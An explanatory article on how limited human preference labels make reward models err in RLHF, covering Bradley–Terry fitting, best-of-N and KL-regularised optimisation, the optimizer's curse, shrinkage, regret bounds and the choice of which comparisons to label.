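# The optimizer's curse in reward modelling: how errors from a limited set of human labels affect what is optimised, and which labels to buy

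## How is a reward model made from human labels, and what is it used for?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge that response to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a well-paced story. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the reward model to their choices, then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Because the number of comparisons is limited, the scores are partly wrong, so training the language model to score highly favours overrated responses as well as good ones.

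*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) had people pick the best of four texts and trained a language model against a reward model fitted to their picks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to general requests and produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT, about 40 in all, wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to get a starting model for the later stages. This starting model is called the base policy because, in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

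### One comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), uses one example throughout. Two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. A person prefers the Ramaphosa answer, and that judgement is a preference label, which contains no score or reason. Some projects also record how strong the preference was, but they commonly reduce it to a plain choice before training.

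To get from choices to numbers, researchers assume that each response has a true reward, which nobody observes, and that people choose the response with the higher true reward more often than not. The usual version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a true reward of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would pick the Ramaphosa answer. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap, so it would stay the same if both rewards rose by ten. This means that comparisons can't determine where zero lies, and developers choose it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that their contractors' written answers averaged 0.

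A single label is therefore noisy evidence of which response is better. The InstructGPT contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the contractors judged independently, each would have picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6 between the two responses. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and the choices on some must be close to random.

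### From labels to a scoring function

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, any candidate scoring function implies a probability for each choice the labellers made. The product of these probabilities over all M labels is the likelihood of the data, and the fit selects the function that maximises it. In practice, developers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. If the current scores put the Ramaphosa answer ahead by 1, the label preferring it has probability 0.73 and contributes log 0.73, or −0.31, to the total. If the scores put it behind by 1, the same label contributes −1.31. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps to raise the total, and it changes them most for pairs that the scores rank the wrong way round.

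Unlike a table with one entry per response, this procedure can also score responses that nobody has labelled, because all responses share the same parameters. The network first turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features (4,096 of them in the language model LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those features. Liu and colleagues show that, with the features held fixed, fitting the model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. A label on the South African question changes the weights, and so changes the score of every other response with similar features.

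Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models fitted to Reddit summaries on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with human labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Because a reward model scores every summary with the same parameters, its mistakes also carry over to new summaries. The larger model had a bias towards length that affected summaries well beyond the labelled ones. When labellers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

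### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. The alternative is to train the language model by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Both methods produce a new distribution over responses, called the optimised policy.

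Reinforcement learning on the score alone doesn't limit how far the model moves from the base policy, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from it. One reason, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is to keep the model from writing texts too different from those the reward model was trained on. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, developers draw many responses from the optimised policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the base policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is 0 when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of 1 nat means that the optimised policy makes its own responses about 2.7 times as probable as the base policy does, on a geometric average.

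The training objective is then

average estimated reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

where β is the optimisation pressure. The policy that maximises this has an exact form: each response's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(β × estimated reward). Take a prompt with only two possible responses, a common one with base probability 0.9 and a rare one with 0.1, and let the rare one score 2 points higher. At β = 1 the rare response rises from 10% to 45%, at a divergence of 0.41 nats. At β = 2 it reaches 86%, at 1.58 nats. Actual training only approximates this ideal.

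Many papers, including Stiennon's and Ouyang's, use β for the weight on the penalty, so a larger β means gentler optimisation. The formula above follows *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which uses β for the inverse of that weight. That paper also uses a KL budget K, which caps the divergence instead of penalising it.

The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states explicitly that KL-regularised training reweights what the base model can already produce. Best-of-N has the same limit because it chooses among samples from the base model.

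Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but one can still work out how far it moves from the base policy. The usual formula is

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so it grows slowly with N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a short derivation of the formula. Each response is described by u, the share of the base policy's output that it outscores. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, u has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws gives the formula.

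*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives a larger value from N = 5 onward. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that N draws rarely contain a repeat, which is usually true of a paragraph of free text but not of a yes-or-no answer.

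### Why labels are scarce

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of one human comparison at about $1.30, counting only the annotator's pay. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes. A team of fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, required three to five annotators for each of the 40,476 samples in a public Nvidia dataset. They used more than 6,400 annotators, who needed relevant degrees for the science questions and work experience for the programming ones.

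Buying labels is harder than the price per label suggests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small contract with a data company as costing around $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. Developers also want labels on responses from their current family of models, so old labels lose value, although Lambert acknowledges there is little public evidence for this. Adding labels also brings only modest gains. In the summarisation work, doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%.

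A language model can also label pairs, at one or two cents each, and Banerjee and colleagues found that this synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where they tried both. This is a serious objection to buying human labels, at least on a small budget. But the gains from synthetic data flattened out before $1,000, probably because the models that generated and judged the data limited how good the results could get. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human labels overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models tested; on summarisation, human labels never overtook it. The results were also scored by a language model, which agreed with one human annotator on 72% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and with another on 76%. Synthetic labels show which answers the judging model rates higher, so where answers can't be checked mechanically, someone still has to find out whether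 people agree with those ratings.

### The question, and how researchers measure the answer

Generating responses costs much less than labelling them. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore propose generating many responses to each prompt, then choosing which pairs to send to people. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts make 45,000 possible pairs, and a label budget of M = 5,000 covers one in nine. Han and colleagues look for the M labels that give the optimised policy the highest true reward, whereas most earlier rules for choosing comparisons aim at accurate preferences or an accurate reward model. These aims can differ because an error on a response does no harm if the optimised policy never produces that response.

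A response's estimated reward can differ from its true reward, even when both are measured from the same zero point. For example, response A might have an estimated reward of 2.1 and a true reward of 1.2, while response B has an estimated reward of 1.8 and a true reward of 1.6. Best-of-2 keeps A because its estimated reward is higher, even though B is the better response.

- Reward error is estimated reward minus true reward, for any response: 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. Its root-mean-square size is ε, which depends on the distribution of responses over which one averages.
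- Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value, here 0.9. Picking the highest estimate tends to make it positive, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.
- Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one: 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

Had A's true reward been 1.7, the disappointment would still have been 0.4, but the regret would have been zero.

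Nobody can compute any of this directly from human labels, because true reward is hidden, and estimating it from fresh comparisons at every level of optimisation would take a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model, and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of those labels. They optimised against each small model and measured the gold score of the result. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

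This setup makes true reward measurable but is less realistic. In Gao's version, the gold model always labels the response it scores higher as the better one, so its labels are more consistent than any person's. Aouad and colleagues also ran a version with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. A deeper limitation is that the gold model is itself a network fitted to human labels, so a response that exploits one of its flaws counts as truly good. A small network may also be able to imitate a larger network of the same family more easily than a person. The direction of the effects in such studies is therefore more trustworthy than their size. Some human evidence supports the direction. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to judge summaries from policies optimised more and more strongly, and the summaries first improved and then got worse,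 while the reward model's predictions stayed high.

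## Why does the option that looks best tend to disappoint?

In the example above, best-of-2 kept response A, whose estimated reward was 0.9 too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis. Smith and Winkler considered decisions where a $50,000 consulting study estimates the value of each alternative, and finding the true values might cost millions. A company that picked an alternative at random would, on average, get the estimated value. But companies pick the alternative with the highest estimate, and an alternative is more likely to rank first when its error is positive.

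The proof is short. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, c for the chosen option and b for the option that is truly best. The version in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) is then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The last term is the error on one fixed option, so it averages zero. The first term, the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, it averages exactly zero only if the errors never change which option ranks first.

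The observation predates the name "optimizer's curse". Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, traces it to corporate finance and to Brown's *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (1974). Brown noted that a firm's estimates for the projects it adopts will look too optimistic, because the firm turns down projects with low estimates. Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, supplied the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a decision-maker expected and what happened. A closely related idea in auction theory is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins a contract is often the one who most underestimated its cost. Many recent papers use "winner's curse" for both.

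### Three options

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. Regret is zero because every choice is equally good. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

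Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler also considered true values a fixed gap apart, such as −1, 0 and 1. The 2006 article gave disappointments that were too small, because of an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
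| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article gave 0.22 for a gap of 1. The corrected number is large given that the decision-maker picks the best option nearly three times in four. Choosing correctly doesn't prevent disappointment, because even the best option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive.

Errors that all the options share do much less harm. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by half a unit on average. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high as often as it is too low, and the average disappointment is zero. Similarly, an error common to every response to a prompt does not affect which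 response wins in best-of-N.

### How much of the apparent advantage is real?

Smith and Winkler's example fixes the true values. If they vary too, we can calculate both how much selection gains and how far the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value on average. Suppose the true values of N options follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², and the estimates add independent Gaussian errors with variance τ². If the options are responses from the base policy, τ corresponds to ε, the root-mean-square reward error. Let a be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for N = 3 and 2.51 for N = 100.

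The estimates have variance σ² + τ², so the highest one lies a√(σ² + τ²) above the mean on average. Part of that lead is real and part is error. Because both parts are Gaussian and independent, each accounts for a share of the lead proportional to its variance, so the real share is σ²/(σ² + τ²). Multiplying this out gives

true value of the chosen option, above the mean = σ²a / √(σ² + τ²)

disappointment = τ²a / √(σ² + τ²)

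The best available option lies aσ above the mean on average, and regret is aσ minus the first of these quantities. With σ = τ = 1, the averages are:

| N | Highest estimate | True value of chosen option | Disappointment | True value of best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |

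Going from 3 options to 100 roughly triples the disappointment, but it also triples the true gain. In this model, considering more options always raises the expected true value of the one chosen, even though its estimate overstates that value by more. But in Stiennon's summarisation study, human labellers rated summaries as worse under strong optimisation, and no choice of σ and τ produces that result. At least one of the model's assumptions (independent errors, equal noise, Gaussian tails, no bias) must therefore fail for reward models.

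Better measurement reduces both disappointment and regret. At N = 100, halving τ to 0.5 cuts disappointment from 1.77 to 0.56 and regret from 0.73 to 0.26. Halving τ takes four times as much data if each estimate is an average of independent measurements.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how to correct the results of A/B tests, shows that disappointment equals regret plus the difference between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option. In the first row of the table, that difference is 1.20 − 0.85 = 0.35 and regret is 0.25, so disappointment is 0.60. For unbiased estimates the difference averages zero or more, by the second inequality in the proof, so average regret is never larger than average disappointment. It can be much smaller, as when all three options were worth zero and regret was therefore zero.

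### Shrinking the estimates

If half of the winner's lead is error, one can halve the lead before believing it. This is the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed and described as "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker starts with a prior, a distribution of true values that seems plausible before seeing any estimates, and replaces each estimate with its posterior mean, the average true value given the estimates. In the Gaussian model,

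posterior mean = prior mean + σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (estimate − prior mean)

This adjustment towards the prior mean is called shrinkage. With 100 options and σ = τ = 1, it reduces the winning estimate from 3.55 to 1.77, the average true value of the chosen option.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the average disappointment even without the Gaussian assumption. An option's posterior mean is its average true value over all the situations that would produce the same estimates. Because the choice depends only on those estimates, the chosen option's true value equals its posterior mean on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that this rule also gives the highest average payoff of any rule based on the estimates. Each such rule's average payoff is the average posterior mean of the options it picks, and no rule can pick options with higher posterior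 means than this one does.

Shrinkage doesn't always improve the choice. If all options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, it applies the same increasing linear function to every estimate, so their order stays the same. Take responses A and B again, with estimated rewards of 2.1 and 1.8 and true rewards of 1.2 and 1.6. With a prior mean of 0 and the prior and noise variances both equal to 1, the posterior means are 1.05 and 0.90, so best-of-2 still keeps A. The disappointment falls from 0.9 to −0.15, meaning that A is now slightly better than its estimate, but the regret is still 0.4.

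Now suppose B's estimate is more reliable, with an error variance of 0.25, perhaps because people had labelled four times as many responses like it. B's posterior mean rises to 1.8/1.25 = 1.44 and A's stays at 1.05. The choice switches to B, and the regret falls to zero. So shrinkage reduces regret only when it treats options differently, which requires their noise or priors to differ. An ordinary reward model returns one score per response and no measure of that score's noise, so using shrinkage this way in best-of-N would require a separate estimate of each score's uncertainty.

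Shrinkage can also change the choice when one option has a known value. Rasmusen considers a manager whose current policy is worth 100 and who has noisy estimates of the value of new policies. New policies average 90 with a standard deviation of 15, and the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 15. A new policy that looks worth 105 has a posterior mean of 97.5, so the manager should keep the current one and switch only if the estimate is above 110. If the errors had a standard deviation of 40, that threshold would be 171. This rule maximises expected profit, though it looks overly cautious from outside.

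### Where the prior comes from

All of this relies on having the right prior, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the probability distributions would come from. The prior matters even in the simple model. Suppose σ = τ = 1 and N = 100, but the decision-maker believes that σ is 2. The shrunken estimate is then 2.84, and the disappointment is 1.06 instead of zero. If the decision-maker believes that σ is 0.5, the result is better than estimated by the same amount. Neither mistake changes which option is chosen here, but a wrong prior can do so when the noise is unequal. If the prior variance for A and B is 9 instead of 1, A again has the higher shrunken estimate, 1.89 to B's 1.75.

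Using a very wide prior to be safe doesn't prevent disappointment, because it barely shrinks the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that the guarantee that posterior means won't disappoint is an average over true values that follow the prior. If true values did vary that widely, the options would lie so far apart that noise would rarely decide the winner. But people usually choose a wide prior because they know little, and the true values may lie close together.

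Another approach, empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the options. It uses the average of all the estimates as the prior mean and calculates σ² from the variation in the estimates that noise doesn't explain. Berman and colleagues note that the estimate of σ² is very noisy when there are few options, and that an option that really is far better than the rest gets pulled down too much.

Companies that run thousands of A/B tests have enough past results to try this at scale. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Meta that also adjusts the amount of shrinkage to the characteristics of each experiment. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) say they were motivated by the sensitivity of Bayesian estimates to the prior, which is arguably greater after selection. In simulations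 and in Meta's experiments, the method reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

### Corrections that don't need a prior

One can avoid needing a prior by choosing the winner on one half of the data and estimating its value on the other half. The errors in the second half had no influence on the choice, so the new estimate is unbiased. But Berman and colleagues show that choosing on half the data raises regret. If two options have true values that differ by 1, and their estimates from all the data each have a standard error of 1, choosing on all the data gives an average regret of 0.24 and choosing on half gives 0.31. Another correction, the bootstrap, resamples the data to estimate how much selection has inflated the winner's estimate, then subtracts that amount. This doesn't change which option was chosen, so regret stays the same.

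Berman and colleagues recommended the uncorrected estimates in every setting where the aim was low regret, including simulations calibrated to a commercial testing platform. Their main experiments had two options. Shrinking two estimates towards their midpoint can't swap their order, so those experiments couldn't have shown that correction can improve the choice when noise is unequal. Gelman's 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse* says that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them. That is right for options measured equally well, but it was wrong for A and B once their noise differed.

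Correcting the bias can improve a decision when the bias inflates some options more than others. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for estimating how much a whole decision procedure overstates its performance, without refitting it on many subsets of the data. They tested the formula by choosing how cautiously to optimise a 40-asset portfolio with 100 observations. The uncorrected estimates were too optimistic for every setting, and the estimates from five-fold cross-validation were too pessimistic. The formula's estimates tracked true performance closely enough to identify the best setting.

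These methods mostly assume that the estimates are unbiased before selection. Fitted models often give biased estimates, because the model is too simple or because regularisation, which guards against overfitting, pulls predictions towards zero where data are sparse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the resulting error can be. In their example, the treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a peak, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited, noiseless data fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak has height 1 and lies at a dose of 0.99, the line's root-mean-square error is below 0.06. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst picks a dose of 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help,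 because each half gives the same line.

Here the disappointment and the regret are both about as large as they could be, although the model is accurate almost everywhere. A reward model is also a fitted function, so judging it by its average error can be misleading.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the 22–75% range of published estimates for the real problem. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and the researchers behind one of those estimates have since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't rely on a fitted model. But of 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in one leading journal over a decade, 53 used the weaker method, which does rely on one.

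### Selection noise in self-improvement loops

Language models that revise their own instructions provide a direct test of these ideas, because it is easy to score each revision again on new questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models write four new versions of their instructions at a time, score them on a small set of questions, and keep the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 separate questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse.

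Their selection model is the Gaussian model above plus an error that all four candidates share, because each is compared with the same current version. They tested it by choosing winners on part of the data and checking them on the rest. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the task and model. The Gaussian formula predicted such ratios with an average error of 0.064. Its predictions were too high where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because a Gaussian gives such cases too little probability.

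In a pre-registered experiment, the loops' final scores on their own 16 questions exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Less noise also led to better choices in classifying questions by type, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on school mathematics problems, though no method gained more than 3.1 points there.

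GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, gave the clearest example of disappointment changing with little change in true performance. In its longer runs on question classification, GEPA gained 18.5 points of true accuracy when it selected prompts on 16 questions and 19.0 points when it selected them on 256. It overstated the gain by 26.5 points with 16 questions and didn't overstate it with 256. The two settings differed in more than noise, because scoring on fewer questions let GEPA try about ten times as many prompts within the same budget.

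Hu and Tang also tried accepting changes more cautiously. For a single decision with independent errors, Rasmusen's rule is best. It requires a larger measured gain when the average proposal is more harmful or the test is noisier. Over whole runs with 16 questions, a Bayesian rule of this kind ended 2.1 points below keeping whichever version scored better, and choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear, but there was no sign of an improvement. This may be because the loops reused the same questions every round. The current version had won partly by luck, so its inflated score already made it hard to replace, and an extra threshold may have done little except reject real improvements.

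Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used for selection did remove the average bias from the reported gain, and it cut the gain's root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

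## How much does it cost to act on an estimate?

Unlike disappointment, regret is zero whenever the best option is chosen, however inflated its estimate. Regret is a standard measure in statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950 to compare ways of acting on data. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) explains the theory and argues that economists should use it to judge their models.

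### Judging a rule by its maximum regret

Wald studied statistical decision functions, which are rules that assign an action to every possible dataset. One such rule is "fit a reward model to the labels, then keep the highest-scoring of N responses". To evaluate a rule, an analyst lists every state of the world that seems possible (the state space), then works out how well the rule would do in each state on average across many fresh datasets.

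Usually no rule is best in every state. An analyst with a prior can average over the states, which again means choosing the highest posterior mean. Without a credible prior, the analyst can compare the rules' worst cases instead. One way is to choose the rule with the highest minimum welfare across states. Leonard Savage called this criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, and in common problems it leads to the same action whatever the data show. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in the problems it covers, such rules always preserve the status quo. Manski prefers to compare rules by maximum regret, the largest expected regret that a rule has in any state. A rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible choice in every state.

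For a choice between two options, expected regret is the probability of choosing the worse one times the difference in value. Manski gives the example of a medical trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments. Choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial has a maximum regret of 0.01, so even in the worst state, patients' average success rate is one percentage point lower than if they had all received the better treatment. Adopting the new treatment only if it passes a conventional significance test has a maximum regret of 0.05. The test reduces how often doctors switch to a worse treatment, but it also makes them miss real improvements more often.

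Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that removing an unattractive option can change which of the others has the lowest maximum regret. Manski replies that this matters only if it lowers welfare, and that there is generally a minimax-regret choice that no other option beats in every state. A more practical difficulty is that maximum regret depends on the state space, which the analyst has to choose.

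### As-if optimisation

Manski mainly criticises as-if optimisation, which means fitting a model and then choosing the option that would be best if the estimates were exactly right. Best-of-N sampling works this way because it treats the estimated reward as the true one. The usual defence, that estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, holds only if the truth is among the states the model includes. Manski therefore argues that an analyst should test a model-based rule in every state that seems possible, including those the model excludes.

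In Utah, for example, courts sentenced 11% of a group of young male offenders to confinement. Of those confined, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% of those who were not confined. If judges had assigned sentences at random, these figures would favour never confining anyone. But judges may have confined the offenders who were most likely to offend again, and nobody knows how either group would have done under the other sentence. The share who committed no new offence could be anywhere from 3% to 92% if everyone were confined, and from 36% to 47% if nobody were.

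Confining everyone therefore has a maximum regret of 0.47 − 0.03, or about 0.45 before rounding, and confining nobody has one of about 0.55. So confinement is the minimax-regret choice, the opposite of the as-if choice, and a larger sample would not change this. However, the result depends heavily on the state space, and ruling out a success rate above 81% under universal confinement reverses it. Discarding rules that are worse in every state doesn't settle the choice either. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that no rule is worse than another in every state when even unlimited data would leave the answer open.

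Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, calculated what a wrong model can cost. In their main example, a doctor chooses between surveillance and surgery. Surveillance is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill, while surgery is worth U either way. The doctor should operate if the probability of illness exceeds 1 − U. There are four equally large groups of patients, numbered 0 to 3, and any combination of illness probabilities is possible. Dominitz and Manski searched 194,481 combinations for the highest regret that each prediction method could produce with unlimited data:

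| Prediction method | U = 0.5 in every group | U = 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Separate estimate for each group | 0 | 0 |
| One average for all patients | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Straight line through the groups | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Logistic curve | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Classifier with the fewest errors | 0.13 | 0.31 |

In the second column of results, a straight line fitted to unlimited data is no better in the worst case than having no data, and the logistic curve is slightly worse. The classifier goes from the best of the wrong models to the worst, because it minimises the number of wrong predictions regardless of how much loss each one causes.

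The best threshold for a correct model is also not always the best for an incorrect one. When U = 0.5, the best threshold for a correct model is 0.5, but using 0.3 or 0.7 cuts the straight line's maximum regret from 0.34 to 0.30. *Limit Regret in Binary Treatment Choice with Misspecified Plug-In Predictors*, an earlier version of the paper, recommends choosing the model, the fitting method and the thresholds together. Knowing more about the world helped much more than adjusting the threshold. If the doctor knows that the risk of illness never falls from one group to the next, the line's maximum regret drops to 0.08 and the logistic curve's to 0.05.

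More data can even increase the maximum regret. The straight line had a maximum regret of 0.25 with ten patients per group and 0.34 with unlimited data. Dominitz and Manski explain this with a doctor who uses a threshold of 0.1 when the correct one is 0.5. If the true probability of illness is 0.15, a doctor with unlimited data always operates unnecessarily. With ten patients, the estimate exceeds 0.1 only 46% of the time, so noise often prevents the mistake.

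### From errors to regret

Whatever the model, a short calculation shows which errors can cause regret. As before, write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, c for the chosen option and b for the one that is truly best. Then

μ_b − μ_c = (μ_b − V_b) − (V_c − V_b) + (V_c − μ_c)

The left side is the regret. The middle bracket is never negative, because c has the highest estimate, so dropping it gives

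regret ≤ (μ_b − V_b) + (V_c − μ_c)

Regret is at most the underestimate of the best option plus the overestimate of the chosen one, so it is at most twice the largest error on any option. The reward model overestimated the chosen response, A, by 0.9 and the better response, B, by 0.2, so the bound is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. A's estimate exceeded B's by 0.3, and subtracting this from the bound gives the actual regret of 0.4.

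Errors on the other options don't enter the bound, though they can affect which option is chosen. A small average error therefore guarantees little. If the root-mean-square error over N equally weighted options is ε, the two errors in the bound can add up to as much as √(2N) × ε, which is about 14ε for 100 options. In Bastani and colleagues' dose example, nearly all the error was at the dose the analyst picked.

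Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, bound regret by an error averaged over situations. They study decisions such as choosing a delivery route, where the cost of each road depends on features such as the time of day. In each situation, their error measure covers the predicted costs of all the roads, so a large error on one route can't be averaged away by accurate predictions for the others.

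### Two options and a smooth choice

How quickly regret falls as data accumulate depends on the kind of decision. Suppose first that there are two options whose true values differ by Δ, and that the estimated difference is unbiased and Gaussian with standard error s/√M. Here s measures the noise in a single observation. The worse option wins if the error exceeds Δ in the wrong direction, so

expected regret = Δ × Φ(−Δ√M/s)

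where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If Δ is tiny, mistakes are common but cheap. If Δ is many standard errors, they would be expensive but almost never happen. The product is largest when Δ is about 0.75 standard errors. The probability of a mistake is then about 23%, and the regret is 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, standard errors:

worst-case expected regret ≈ 0.17s/√M

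This agrees with the medical trial. With 145 patients per treatment and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 0.059, and 0.17 times that is 0.01.

The worst case rises slowly as the number of options grows. For L treatments tested on n patients each, with outcomes in a range of width V, Manski reports an upper bound on maximum regret of V√(ln L / n). With n fixed, going from 10 treatments to 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of 1.7, although the trial needs 100 times as many patients in total.

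Now suppose instead that the decision is a quantity x, such as how much to invest, and that its value is θx − x²/2. The best choice is x = θ, which is worth θ²/2. Someone who only has an estimate t of θ chooses x = t, which is worth θt − t²/2. The regret is the difference:

θ²/2 − θt + t²/2 = (t − θ)²/2

So regret is exactly half the squared error. If the estimate is unbiased with standard error s/√M, expected regret is s²/(2M). With s = 1, the two cases compare as follows:

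| M | Two options, worst case | Smooth choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0054 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.00005 |

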